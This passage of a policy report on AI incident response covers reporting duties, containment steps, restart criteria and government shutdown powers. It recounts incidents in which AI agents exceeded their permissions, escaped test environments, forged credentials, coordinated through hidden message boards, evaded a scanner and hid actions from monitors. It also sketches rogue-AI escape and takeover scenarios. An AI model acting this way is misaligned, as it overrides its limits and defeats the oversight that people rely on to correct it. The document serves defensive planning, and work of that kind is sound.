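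The developer has to record near misses as they happen. According to the EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, information about the run-up to an incident is often scattered, and companies may lose or overwrite it before they learn of the incident. Companies therefore commit under the Code to processes for tracking and documenting it in advance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

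### Protection for people who report

The ordinary reporting chain fails if a manager in it wants to suppress the report. California and Illinois require large developers to run an internal channel through which certain employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee each month on its investigation, and officers and directors must see the disclosures every quarter, except where a disclosure accuses one of them. These employees can also report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not punish them for doing so. In a California court, once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

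The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices agents leaving messages on them might not be covered, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law. The California bill originally covered contractors too, but an amendment removed them.

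New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter considered existing legal protections for them too limited, and recommended that the AI Office open its own channel for anonymous disclosures.

A company can go further than the law by protecting everyone who works on its systems, including contractors, and by letting them report without going through their manager. It should also protect people whose reports are mistaken, since most early reports will be.

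### Flooded recipients and exposed senders

A reporting chain filters alerts before they reach the recipient, as the staged conferences did in the US missile warning system. Developers can object that early reporting would produce too many false alarms, but that concern applies mainly to reports sent straight from automatic monitors, most of whose alerts are false. The state laws seem more likely to cause the opposite problem, with definitions so demanding that recipients get almost no reports. California's first annual report should give some evidence either way.

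The worry that a report exposes its sender to legal action is better founded. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack, Schneier asked why it should not face criminal charges. Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The state laws grant no immunity for what a developer reports, and in Illinois the attorney general both receives the reports and sues for penalties. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to say as little as possible.

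Legislators can reduce this risk without excusing the underlying conduct. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. All three states require only a few basic facts at first and let the developer correct them later. This matters because OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to revise their early accounts. Staying silent is also risky, because a developer can't count on controlling when an incident becomes public. Hugging Face published details of the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

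### A report is not a response

Requiring developers to report incidents does not ensure that the recipient can act on the reports. California's emergency office must review what developers send, and may pass it on, but Senate Bill 53 does not give it the power to stop a model. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* questioned whether the office would know what to do with a report of a deceptive AI system. In Europe, the Code's drafters praised the AI Office's technical staff but wanted its safety unit expanded to 100 people. They also complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

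Before relying on an office that receives incident reports, a planner should send it a test report at night and measure how long it takes for someone who understands the report to call back. If nobody calls, the developer still has to meet the legal deadline for reporting, but its plan should assume that the office won't help in the first hours.

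## What the organisation running the system does to contain it and recover

In the first hours of an incident, the organisation running the AI system will probably have to contain it without outside help. Staff need a procedure they can follow at night, before anyone knows why the system is misbehaving.

### The standard cycle, and how AI differs from malware

Many security teams base their procedures for intrusions and malicious software on NIST's guide to computer security incidents, Special Publication 800-61. Gruetzemacher relies on Revision 2, from 2012, which has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and work after the incident. Revision 3 replaced it in April 2025. It organises the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and advises teams to apply lessons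 as soon as they learn them. It omits most of the earlier step-by-step advice because NIST decided that the details now change too often for one document. A company can use Revision 3 to divide up responsibilities, but it has to write its own instructions for stopping an agent.

Procedures for removing malware will not be enough. Engineers can usually remove malware by wiping the machine and reinstalling clean software, but if an agent's behaviour comes from its training, a fresh copy of the model is likely to behave the same way. Messages left by agents can also restart an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead because another agent had written "GO" on their message board. A virus scanner would not flag such a message, so engineers have to search for these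 messages themselves before restarting any agents.

The developer can stop the model at the source and read its reasoning, which gives it an advantage over the victim of ordinary malware. But unlike malware, the model may have thousands of legitimate customers who depend on it and would lose access if the developer switched it off.

### What to prepare

**Authority.** The on-call engineer must be able to stop any run without asking permission. Only someone more senior should be able to approve a restart. OpenAI had an AI safety incident response plan before the July attack, but has since had to write clearer rules on when staff escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

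A deployer should keep **an inventory of running agents** that lists each agent's model version, owner, machines, credentials and tools, and the command that stops it. On 29 July, ten days after it began shutting down the test, OpenAI was still finding versions of the main model from the July attack. The deployer should also record which parts of its business would stop along with each agent.

**Separate communications.** In July, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, so they might have been able to read the responders' plans. Responders need a phone line and accounts that don't use the company's normal login system, and a contact list on paper.

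**Continuity for customers.** A developer can keep an earlier model ready to take over, but if the two models are closely related, the earlier one may have the same fault. A deployer is safer with a backup model from another supplier, or with staff who can do the essential work by hand. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence of whether such arrangements work, because the July attack did not interrupt OpenAI's products.

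### Limiting what an agent can reach

An organisation has less to contain if it has already limited what its agents can do. Stix and colleagues propose limiting deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose these because an organisation can control them now, whereas researchers still know too little about which of a model's abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control.

The deployment context is the task and the setting in which the agent performs it. The organisation first decides whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, military use or AI research, and checks whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which the agent can affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection. For each one, the organisation asks whether the task requires it and what else the agent could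 do with it, including any harm it could cause. Permissions are the agent's authorisations to use its affordances, and the organisation should grant only those the task needs.

A hospital's scheduling agent, for example, might need access to the staff calendar but not to patient records. It might be allowed to propose calendar changes for a nurse to approve. If it malfunctioned, the hospital would have to correct a rota and revoke one credential.

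The main weakness of this approach, as the July attack showed, is that a permission works only as long as the software enforcing it does. OpenAI's package server was an affordance the agents needed for their test, but they had no permission to go online through it. They did so anyway by using unknown flaws they found in the server's software, although OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. It is therefore safer to remove an affordance than to restrict it. OpenAI has since moved in this direction, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models.

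Limits on an AI system's access also tend to loosen. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to push AI systems into riskier settings with wider access, and warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant them more. Someone who does not work with the agent should therefore approve any extension of its access.

### The procedure in order

1. The on-call responder names an incident lead.
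2. The lead orders the affected workloads stopped or isolated.
3. Security engineers withdraw every credential the agents held or could have reached.
4. They copy the evidence to storage that the agents cannot reach.
5. Investigators search for copies of the model and for effects outside the organisation.
6. The lead warns everyone affected.
7. Engineers remove the cause.
8. Someone outside the project approves a restart on written conditions.
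9. The organisation reviews the incident and revises the plan.

Several steps will overlap. For example, the lead should warn a victim as soon as investigators identify one, and an engineer who sees an agent attacking another company should stop the agent before looking for someone to lead the response.

A researcher who trained the model knows best what its normal behaviour looks like, while a security engineer knows how intruders spread. If stopping the model would harm the researcher's own project, the security engineer is the better choice to lead the response, though the researcher can still advise.

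The organisation can stop everything or isolate only the affected parts. Isolation lets customers and unaffected projects keep working. A full stop is safer when nobody knows which agents are involved, because isolation depends on barriers that the agents may already have crossed. On 5 July, OpenAI chose to make narrow repairs to its package server, such as blocking one known route to administrator access and removing exposed credentials, but the repairs failed.

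After discovering the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its advanced models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Because this rule depended on what an agent could do, OpenAI did not first have to work out which agents had taken part. This is a good default for research. For a commercial product, the developer can start by switching off the model's tools, which leaves it able to answer questions.

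Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. A company normally controls only its own computers and network connections. If shutting those off does not stop the system, the company has to escalate.

**Automatic or human decision.** An automatic stop is faster than a human decision, but it also acts on false alarms. OpenAI's current rule falls between the two. Its most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure are therefore expected to stop the activity, whereas on 27 June they let the test continue. On 19 July, the rule would have stopped the runs about five hours sooner.

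Some safeguards can already pause an AI system without a person stepping in. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI redesigned its safeguards after a model deliberately bypassed a scanner. The new system monitors a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting round an instruction. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases. Automatic shutdown suits research runs better than agents that control equipment.

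**Immediate halt or observation.** Security teams sometimes watch a human intruder for a while to learn how far the intrusion extends. NIST warned in its 2012 guide that the intruder may use the delay to spread, and that an organisation may be liable if it knowingly lets a compromised system attack others. There is even less reason to watch an AI agent, because the developer can read its logs and reasoning afterwards and the agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Observation makes sense only if the agent has no route out and the lead sets a time limit.

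However, a careless halt can destroy information. Engineers should suspend an agent's virtual machine rather than delete it, to preserve the contents of its memory.

**Which credentials to withdraw.** Engineers should replace every credential the agents could have reached, beginning with keys that can create other credentials, even if some services fail for a few hours. Replacing only the credentials that agents are known to have used would cause less disruption, but it could miss keys like the one agents obtained on 13 July. That was the package server's signing key, which let them forge new administrator credentials. Revoking the forged ones would have been pointless while the agents still had the key.

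Rebuilding a system before copying it can make an incident harder to investigate. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, it also cleared the agents' message board. Copying the server first would have delayed the rebuild but kept the messages in one place for investigators. The organisation should save the agents' instructions, reasoning, commands and network traffic, and the exact version of the model. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the main model in the attack. Deleting them would have removed the risk of someone stealing or reusing the model, but engineers may need it to reproduce the behaviour and test a repair.

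**Copies and effects outside.** Stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. One of OpenAI's agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and kept that access as a base for later attacks. Other agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents' board also contained a complaint about programs on many Hugging Face servers that were reporting back every few minutes. Ordinary programs like these can keep running after the model that wrote them has stopped.

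Investigators should trace each outside connection and ask the owner of the machine at the other end to check that machine. They can also compare the amount of data that left the network with the size of the model's weights. If the records are incomplete, they should assume a copy may exist and keep the incident at a high severity level.

**Finding and warning victims** needs its own staff, since the people containing the incident will not have time to write the warnings and answer the replies. Finding the victims can take months. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

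**Repairing the environment or the model.** Engineers can close a gap in the environment quickly and test the result, but a persistent agent may look for another. When OpenAI's rebuild removed the message board, agents made a new one by encoding messages in directory names. Retraining addresses that tendency. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task. Retraining takes longer, and good results in training may not carry over to new situations. A developer usually needs both repairs. A deployer can't retrain someone else's model, so it has to reduce the agent's access or change models.

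In July, OpenAI described a sensible way to restart a system in stages. During limited, supervised use of an internal model that could work alone for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under continued monitoring.

It is best to hold a short review of the incident before restarting the system and a full one afterwards. Memories are fresh at the first review, but it may get the cause wrong. More evidence is available by the second, but if that were the only review, the organisation might restart the system without having learned anything.

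### What OpenAI stopped in 2026, and how it restarted

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the pause announced in August was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The table lists that pause with the company's other stops after the July events.

| What OpenAI stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting | What is known about the condition |
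|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests, after the package server failed | About 2 days, 5 to 7 July | Repairs to the server | Insufficient: agents were online again on 8 July |
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Different for each workload; many runs of the Astra model were still paused on 18 August | Each workload meets new security requirements | OpenAI judged each case itself |
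| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | 2 weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI reported the improvements without a published pass mark |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Working safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" | OpenAI did not say in August how much evidence would be enough |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI tested and repaired its defences, then decided to restart |

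The September pause, which began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, has therefore ended. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question the decision beforehand.

OpenAI did more before this restart than before the one on 7 July. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environments. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they should have been unable to contact. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

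One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its maintainers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Organisations that depend on outside software to contain an agent should therefore check which version they are running.

The company concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be routes that are hard to exploit but that the monitors would miss, and easy ones that the monitors would catch. Accepting some easy routes is reasonable if the monitoring is reliable, because responders can then stop an agent that gets out.

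Earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, examined the monitoring as it stood on 21 July and found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Nobody outside the company has therefore confirmed a central part of the argument for restarting.

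### Why restart criteria give way

Commercial pressure affects the decision to restart a system more than the decision to stop it. When an alert arrives, the danger is obvious and nobody yet knows how long the stop will last. Two weeks later the danger seems to have passed, while computers are idle, a product is late and competitors are still working. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The managers who judge whether the system is safe may also run the delayed projects.

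Vague conditions are the first to fail, because a company can relax them without changing the wording. In September, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems that it finds it cannot safeguard sufficiently, which leaves OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient. A precise condition is harder to evade, but a company can still withdraw it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Companies would be under less pressure to relax or withdraw their conditions if competitors were subject to the same ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that tools were needed to coordinate the pace of development between companies and countries.

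Strict criteria can delay safety research as well as products, which is why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Nobody can write detailed conditions before knowing what went wrong, but a plan can set general ones in advance, such as finding the cause, repairing it and testing the stop command. The incident lead should add the specific conditions before repairs begin, when nobody knows which will be hard to meet. Anyone who later weakens a condition should have to record the reason and sign it.

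Numbers make the conditions easier to check, but they can be misleading. Suppose testers let agents try to escape 3,000 times and none succeeds. At 95 per cent confidence, the escape rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of attempts, or one in 1,000. At that rate, a developer running a million agents a day would face 1,000 escapes daily. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 attempts are too few to establish that, and models may also behave better in tests than in use. If the developer restarted with 1,000 runs a day, the same rate would mean about one escape a day, which responders could handle. Each increase in daily runs should depend on the results so far.

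### How an outside reviewer can check

Before the restart, a reviewer needs the written conditions for it, with the date of every change. To test the repairs rather than rely on the company's summary of them, the reviewer should repeat the attacks from the incident, check whether workloads picked at random from the inventory run under the new controls, and order an unannounced stop.

Redwood Research has argued that outsiders should check whether developers have enough evidence for their claims about risk, and cites METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage as an example. Before a system is restarted, outside reviewers could similarly check whether the evidence supports the claim that it is safe enough to run.

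The value of such a review depends on the terms of access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

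METR obtained better terms in an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers of the OpenAI review did not have.

Companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. To protect against both risks, a company could redact technical details, but not the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer would publish a list marking each condition as met, not met, or unable to verify. Deployers could require this list before reconnecting the model to their systems.

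## What a government can do when the developer cannot contain the system

Once copies of a model run on other people's machines, the developer can help identify them but cannot switch them off, and the machines' owners may not know the copies are there. A government can then act on the infrastructure the copies need, but this also harms everyone else who uses it.

### Closing down infrastructure in steps

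Gruetzemacher derives the measures a government could take from the five kinds of infrastructure that a system would need to operate worldwide. The table lists the five roughly from least to most damaging to shut down. Gruetzemacher puts the first three in the middle severity class and the last two in the highest. Gruetzemacher describes the damage only in general terms, so the entries on particular services are illustrations.

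| Infrastructure and measure | Hospitals | Payments | Food | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres: close selected clusters or cloud regions | Some records and booking systems fail | Some banks and card processors stop | Orders and deliveries slow down | Some websites and apps fail |
| Networks: divide or close them | No shared records or remote specialists | Card payments and transfers stop | Shops cannot reorder; shortages within days | Internet and many phone calls fail; radio still works |
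| Robots: disable or recall autonomous machines | Automated deliveries stop | Little effect | Automated warehouses and vehicles stop | Little effect |
| Production: stop factories that could supply the system | Drugs and spare parts run short over weeks | Little effect at first | Processing and packaging may stop | Replacement equipment runs short |
| Power: cut the supply | Generators run until the fuel is gone; patients on life support at home are in danger first | Cash machines fail too | Refrigeration and water pumps fail | Phone masts fail as batteries run down |

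Gruetzemacher expects that an incident that closing one data centre could not contain would usually involve copies or agents in many places, so closing two or three would seldom be enough. The next step after closing one data centre might therefore be shutting down a whole cloud region or a national network, and officials should prepare for that.

All these measures work only if the authorities can reach the infrastructure the system is using. If copies of the system have moved to home computers, closing data centres would disrupt hospitals and leave those copies running. Gruetzemacher accepts that responders might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Before ordering a closure, officials should ask how many of the known copies it would stop. A national measure also would not stop copies running abroad.

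A government can restrict a network without closing it. For example, it could order cloud providers to block very large outgoing transfers. This would make it harder to copy a model's weights, which take up a lot of storage. Card payments, which need little data, would continue. Hospitals would have to wait for some scans and backups, and a slow transfer might still get through. But officials could order such a limit hours or days before they were sure enough to justify a shutdown.

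### Three options with global reach

Vermeer (2025), in the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered a more extreme case, in which a rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened the survival of the US government and the well-being of humanity. He examined three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

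Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be used against a rogue system, neither of which exists yet. "Digital vermin" would be programs with advanced hacking abilities that spread to as many computers as possible and use up computing power, so that the rogue AI has less. They would have to modify themselves to suit new machines and to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the rogue AI's copies and delete them. This would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and the authorities could give the hunter whole data centres, while the rogue AI would be limited to whatever computing power it could find. But a hunter under tight human control might be too constrained to defeat the rogue AI, and one with more independence might become a second rogue AI.

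**A global internet shutdown** would make it harder for the rogue AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. But no single organisation can switch off the internet, so a shutdown would need many companies and operators to cooperate, some of them outside the United States. Traffic could still travel over private cables and satellites, and a capable AI might find routes that ordinary users could not. People would lose systems that run finance, traffic control, public safety and industrial equipment. The rogue AI would also still exist, and responders would have to organise its removal without the internet.

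A government could try to disable the computers running the AI with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by detonating a nuclear weapon in space. Vermeer estimates that strong effects over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much computing equipment would fail, because buildings provide some shielding and large data centres may provide more. The pulse would probably do more reliable damage to the electricity grid, which people depend on as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If the authorities know which data centres to target, cutting their power would be far less dangerous.

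Vermeer finds the AI tools more promising than the other two options but concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends preventing such a crisis and agreeing on coordinated responses with other countries in advance. The analysis is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, so it is no reason for governments to neglect the less drastic steps in the table.

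Vermeer and Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed the RAND paper, differ on the order of measures. Vermeer suggests, as an example, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. Gruetzemacher would use the tools mainly after containment, because they don't immediately cut off the computing power and connections that the rogue AI needs. Gruetzemacher's order seems safer while the tools remain untested, but a hunter that travels over a network can't reach copies of the AI once the connections to them are closed, so responders would have to install it separately in each isolated section.

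### Contain, neutralise, then lift the restrictions

Copies of a contained AI may survive on machines that are switched off or disconnected. If the government restores power and connections before those copies are removed, they can start running again under almost the same conditions as before.

Suppose 1,000 servers each hold a copy of the system when a government closes the national network. Responders clear 990 of them in two days, and the government reopens the network. If the remaining ten copies double every day, there will be 1,000 again within a week. The country would have used up some of its generator fuel and food, and the public would be less patient, so a second closure would be harder to order and to endure. An adversarial system might also have learned from the first closure how the authorities respond.

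Neutralisation may be simple after an accident. For example, if agents from several companies have bid against one another until the electricity supply is exhausted, engineers can disable the mechanism that connects them. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting the affected systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions until checks show that the problem has gone.

Responders may have no proof that they have eliminated an AI that is working against them. Gruetzemacher describes a rogue AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the government is relaxing its restrictions, the program reassembles the model. This scenario is hypothetical, and such a model might run very slowly, but if it happened, a week without activity would be poor evidence that the system was gone.

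Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the system was gone, but Gruetzemacher doubts that a government would do so unless the incident had already come close to threatening human survival. Lifting the restrictions in stages is more practical. The government could restore electricity first and keep networks closed, so that hospitals and water pumps work while any surviving copies remain isolated. Engineers could then reconnect the network one section at a time, beginning with emergency services, and disconnect a section if the system reappeared.

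Waiting also does harm, because shortages worsen each day. The rule should therefore apply only to the restrictions that contain the system, and other recovery work can begin at once. For example, lorries can deliver food under paper orders while the network is down.

### Why resilience should come first

Resilience reduces the harm from both the incident and the government's response. A hospital with paper records, trained staff and a week's fuel can cope whether its network is attacked or the government closes it. The same preparations help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack, so they are useful even if no AI system ever escapes.

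Manual fallbacks, stocks and hardened systems also affect whether leaders will act in time. Suppose a network shutdown would cost $40 billion and, if the alarm is real, prevent $200 billion of harm. On cost alone, officials should order it once they think the chance of a real emergency is above 20 per cent. If manual fallbacks and stocks reduce the cost of the shutdown to $10 billion, and hardened systems reduce the preventable harm to $100 billion, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Officials could then act on weaker evidence, and so probably earlier.

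The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the shutdown always works. In the original case, a shutdown with a one-in-ten chance of working would prevent $20 billion of harm on average and cost $40 billion. Officials should then refuse to order it even if they were certain the emergency was real. Vermeer's global options have this problem because their costs are enormous and their effects are doubtful.

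If drastic measures are easier to authorise, a government could use them too readily or for other purposes, such as silencing protests. The measures themselves can also kill people, as evacuations after nuclear accidents have done. Fuel and food stocks carry little risk of abuse, but a power to close networks, if granted in advance, needs limits and an expiry date.

Gruetzemacher proposes a second kind of resilience, meant to keep containment possible however capable AI systems become. Power stations would keep a physical shutdown control that nobody could override through a computer, and restarting them would take two people who prove their identity in person. Autonomous robots would need regular authorisation from a system under human control, with the check built into their hardware. Any automatic circuit breaker would disconnect equipment if the breaker itself failed. A drawback is that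 robots unable to obtain authorisation during a network shutdown would stop, including those delivering medicine.

Food is a sensible place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on this research, and doubts that existing government plans could cope with a national crisis. A planner can check part of this locally by asking a supermarket chain how many days it could supply its shops without the internet.

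*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes an economic case for resilience. Countries and companies compete for the benefits of AI, but accidents and disruption reduce their net gain. A country or company that adopts AI later but manages the risks better could therefore overtake an early leader. This argument may persuade a finance ministry that considers catastrophe too unlikely to justify spending.

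### Whether a highly capable system would defeat the response

Critics object that an AI system able to cause an emergency on this scale would also defeat the response, because it could anticipate a shutdown, copy itself beforehand and deceive the people in charge. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that the UK's AI Security Institute could not defend the country against a superintelligent system, one far beyond human abilities. It recommends that Britain prohibit the development of such systems and seek a global ban.

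Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of physics, computation and information theory. For example, it could not run without electricity or move a mechanical switch without something to push it. Defenders can build safeguards on such limits without having to outthink the system. Gruetzemacher, who builds on this work, says the aim is to block the reliable methods of attack and leave only those with a substantial risk of failure or discovery, such as persuading people to help.

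The reply shows that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but people still have to build and operate the safeguards. An AI that cannot move a switch may be able to convince an engineer to move it, so restarting a power station should take two people. Gruetzemacher also admits that defenders would need an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep containment possible, and that it is unclear which organisation could manage such a project. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that the effort is worthwhile because defences that stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also work against a hostile state or company using one.

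Vermeer is more optimistic in his paper with Heitzenrater than in his study of the three global options, but the two works are compatible. Safeguards that engineers install in advance can make use of physical limits. Once a rogue AI has spread around the world and no longer needs people to maintain its machines, most of the places where those safeguards would have helped are lost.

The objection is also much weaker in less extreme cases. Jackson applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" to AI. In complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable despite good safety equipment. Jackson expects AI to cause many such accidents, with costs from millions to billions of dollars. Nobody can yet say how common accidents of each size will be, but people ended the known incidents of 2026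 by ordinary means.

A government that fully accepts the objection might prepare nothing beyond a ban. It would then have no plan for a moderately capable system that spreads through a few cloud providers, even though closing accounts and dividing networks could probably stop it. Responders will seldom know at first how capable a system is, so they should try the measures that would work against a weaker one while they find out.

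### Open-weight copies

Open-weight models are hard to contain regardless of how intelligent they are. If a widely downloaded model turned out to be dangerous, a government could order websites to remove it and cloud providers to stop running it, but it could not recall the copies on people's own computers.

A government has options besides recalling the model. A stored copy does nothing until someone runs it, and running many agents on a large model takes enough equipment that a cloud provider or electricity company may notice. Responders can focus on the copies causing harm and on protecting the targets of those copies. A complete ban would also take the model away from defenders, and Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a government should therefore judge whether it could tolerate the model's worst uses.

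### Shutdown laws and other proposals

According to an opinion article in Persuasion, the US government has already forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, by using export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them. This worked because the models ran on computers the company controlled, and most current bills also depend on the developer having that control.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other agencies. Developers that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee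 and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January.

The bill might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, but the attack involved an unreleased model and began in a test. The bill also applies only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a model in its first months on sale, when people know least about how it behaves.

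Other proposals differ on who should control the switch. The AI Emergency Button Act would leave control mainly with developers, according to *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track the bill, and that a version was introduced in the House eight days later. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of higher-risk models, according to Kyler's *Legislation to control AI is promising* (2026).

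California's proposal comes closest to dealing with a developer that has lost control. A state report in November recommended that officials be able to order a shutdown if a developer cannot or will not act, and that the order stay in force during any appeal. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, says developers would have to prepare shutdown procedures with cloud providers. Independent experts would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. According to the state report, models already running on independent servers would still be hard to disable. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

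Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. Businesses need to know these things too. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt their work overnight. An order that named the model versions and essential users, such as hospitals, would give businesses some chance to prepare.

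Other writers want governments to have AI defences. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" that includes AI able to fight back, though mainly against malicious people who use AI. *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, a newsletter post, calls for a national Super-Intelligence Response Team that would outnumber hostile systems as police outnumber violent criminals. The comparison holds only if the defenders' AI stays under control, the point Vermeer found most uncertain. A government could still set up the human part of such a team now, with engineers who know the cloud providers and network operators and have practised isolating a data centre with them.

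## Who leads, with what legal powers, and how other countries are told

Engineers who can isolate a data centre still need an official with the legal authority to order it. A national plan should name a holder and a deputy for each of the six functions in the table. Few of the table's entries come from rules written for AI, and the rest are based on each government's general emergency law and practice.

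| Function | United Kingdom | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assessment | AI Security Institute | Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Several agencies | AI Office |
| Declaring an emergency | Ministers, through emergency regulations | The president, or a governor within a state | Central or local government, depending on scale | Member states |
| Directing the response | Lead department, or COBR in the most serious cases | Not settled for AI | The level of government that is handling the incident | Member states |
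| Ordering a shutdown | No power written for AI | No federal power written for AI | Regulators with broad authority over technology companies | European Commission, for models on the market |
| Informing the public | Lead department or Cabinet Office | Not settled for AI | The level of government that is handling the incident | Member states |
| Ending the emergency | Regulations lapse after 30 days at most, unless ministers make new ones | The president or Congress | The level of government that is handling the incident | Member states |

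Giving one minister several of these functions would save time in the first hours, but some are better kept separate. Technical assessors should report what a system can do and where it is running, and others should judge whether stopping it is worth the damage that would cause. A minister who has closed part of a network has a reason to keep insisting that the danger is real, so someone else should have the power to end the emergency.

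### Britain: a lead department, then COBR

The UK assigns each type of emergency to a lead department. *The Amber Book* (2025), central government's crisis management manual, describes three tiers of response. Local responders such as the police and councils handle many emergencies alone. The lead department steps in when an emergency needs national leadership or support. In the most serious cases, the Cabinet Office coordinates or leads the response across government through COBR, the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

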